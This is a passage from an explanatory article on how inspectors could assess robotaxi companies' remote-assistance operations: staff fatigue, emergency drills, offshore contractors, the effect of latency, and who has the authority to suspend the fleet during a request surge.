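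The companies' letters show why an inspector would need workload data as well as the roster. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gives its remote staff 12-hour shifts. May Mobility says its shifts last about eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. An inspector couldn't tell which schedule is more tiring from shift length alone, because an assistant with three requests an hour tires in a different way from one with 50. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles request help. If wrong answers became more common after the eighth hour, Aurora would have a clear reason to shorten its shifts.

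The legal scholar Matthew Wansley and a co-author argue that regulators should make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies, Smart Cities Dive reported. San Francisco's agencies want emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows, and both on-road and tabletop exercises. A drill should include vehicles that block one another. Stanford CIS noted that this happened during the power cut, and that helping each vehicle separately may not clear the jam. A remote assistant can correctly answer a question about one vehicle without knowing that it has to move before the four behind it can.

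In interviews, the inspector would ask what happens to an agent who makes an honest mistake. Waymo measures its agents by correctness and speed, and after a mistake it immediately withdraws the agent's certification until they have had more training. Agents who lose live work for every error they admit have a reason to keep quiet about the ones nobody noticed. The rule would also remove agents during a surge, when the queue is longest. Still, retraining is not necessarily a punishment, and a wrong answer about a school bus is serious. May Mobility treats removal for fatigue as non-disciplinary, and Aurora forbids retaliation against anyone who reports it. An inspector could test both policies by asking who last used them and what happened next.

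### Contractors and distant sites

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, for contractors that Waymo supervises. Markey's office considers this dangerous because signals take longer to arrive and because these agents hold local driving licences, not American ones. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 from its American centres. That extra tenth of a second hardly matters once a vehicle has stopped, especially if it waits several minutes for a free agent. Agents in the United States also make mistakes, and the wrong answer in Austin came from an agent in Michigan.

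Locating a centre in a distant time zone can help limit fatigue. When it is 5 p.m. in San Francisco in December, it is 9 a.m. the next day in Manila, so a company could staff its evening peak in San Francisco with people in Manila who have just slept, as long as it did not also have them work through their own night.

An inspector would check the contract to see how the contractor is paid. If the contractor earns more for quick answers, its supervisors have a reason to hurry the assistants. If the contract doesn't specify who pays for spare assistants on a quiet day, there will probably be none. The inspector should also ask whether an assistant in Manila who notices that several vehicles have trouble at the same junction can warn someone at Waymo directly, or has to go through two layers of management. To check the training, the inspector could show assistants at each site the same recorded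 scenes, including some with American school buses, and compare their answers.

In 2025, Waymo voluntarily commissioned an outside audit of its remote assistance. The certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one site and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry best practice written by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium. According to Waymo, the audit covered training, daily practice, cybersecurity and whether agents advised the vehicles or drove them. A centre could do well on all of these and still have too few people to handle a power cut.

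### Who can stop the fleet

When requests exceed what the staff can handle, a company can add assistants or reduce the number of vehicles that need them. In the example, each vehicle makes two requests an hour during a power cut. A manager would have to leave only 250 of the 1,000 vehicles in service to return the twelve assistants' combined workload to its normal 500 requests an hour.

Zoox's reply to Markey describes such a control. Its staff monitor how busy the remote assistants are, and when necessary they reduce the number of available robotaxis, bring in more assistants or move work to another centre. As described, this is good practice, but an inspector would ask for the record of the last time staff reduced the number of robotaxis on a busy Saturday, when doing so cost the company fares.

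The speed of a suspension matters as much as the authority to order it. Waymo took 55 minutes to suspend its service after requests surged. In the example, about 100 vehicles are waiting five minutes after the surge begins, and about 540 are waiting after 55 minutes. Waymo's new alert should help, provided that the person who receives it can act without first contacting a vice-president. The inspector could visit at three in the morning, ask the most senior person present to explain how they would stop the fleet, and then ask the assistants whether they believe that explanation.

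The order also has to include a place for the vehicles to go. San Francisco received most of its reports about autonomous vehicles between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides, so a drill that ended when the manager announced the suspension would have missed those two hours. Vehicles can still block a junction after the service is suspended, so the plan should state where they will park, how many roadside crews are on duty and how long the crews need to reach a vehicle that will not move.
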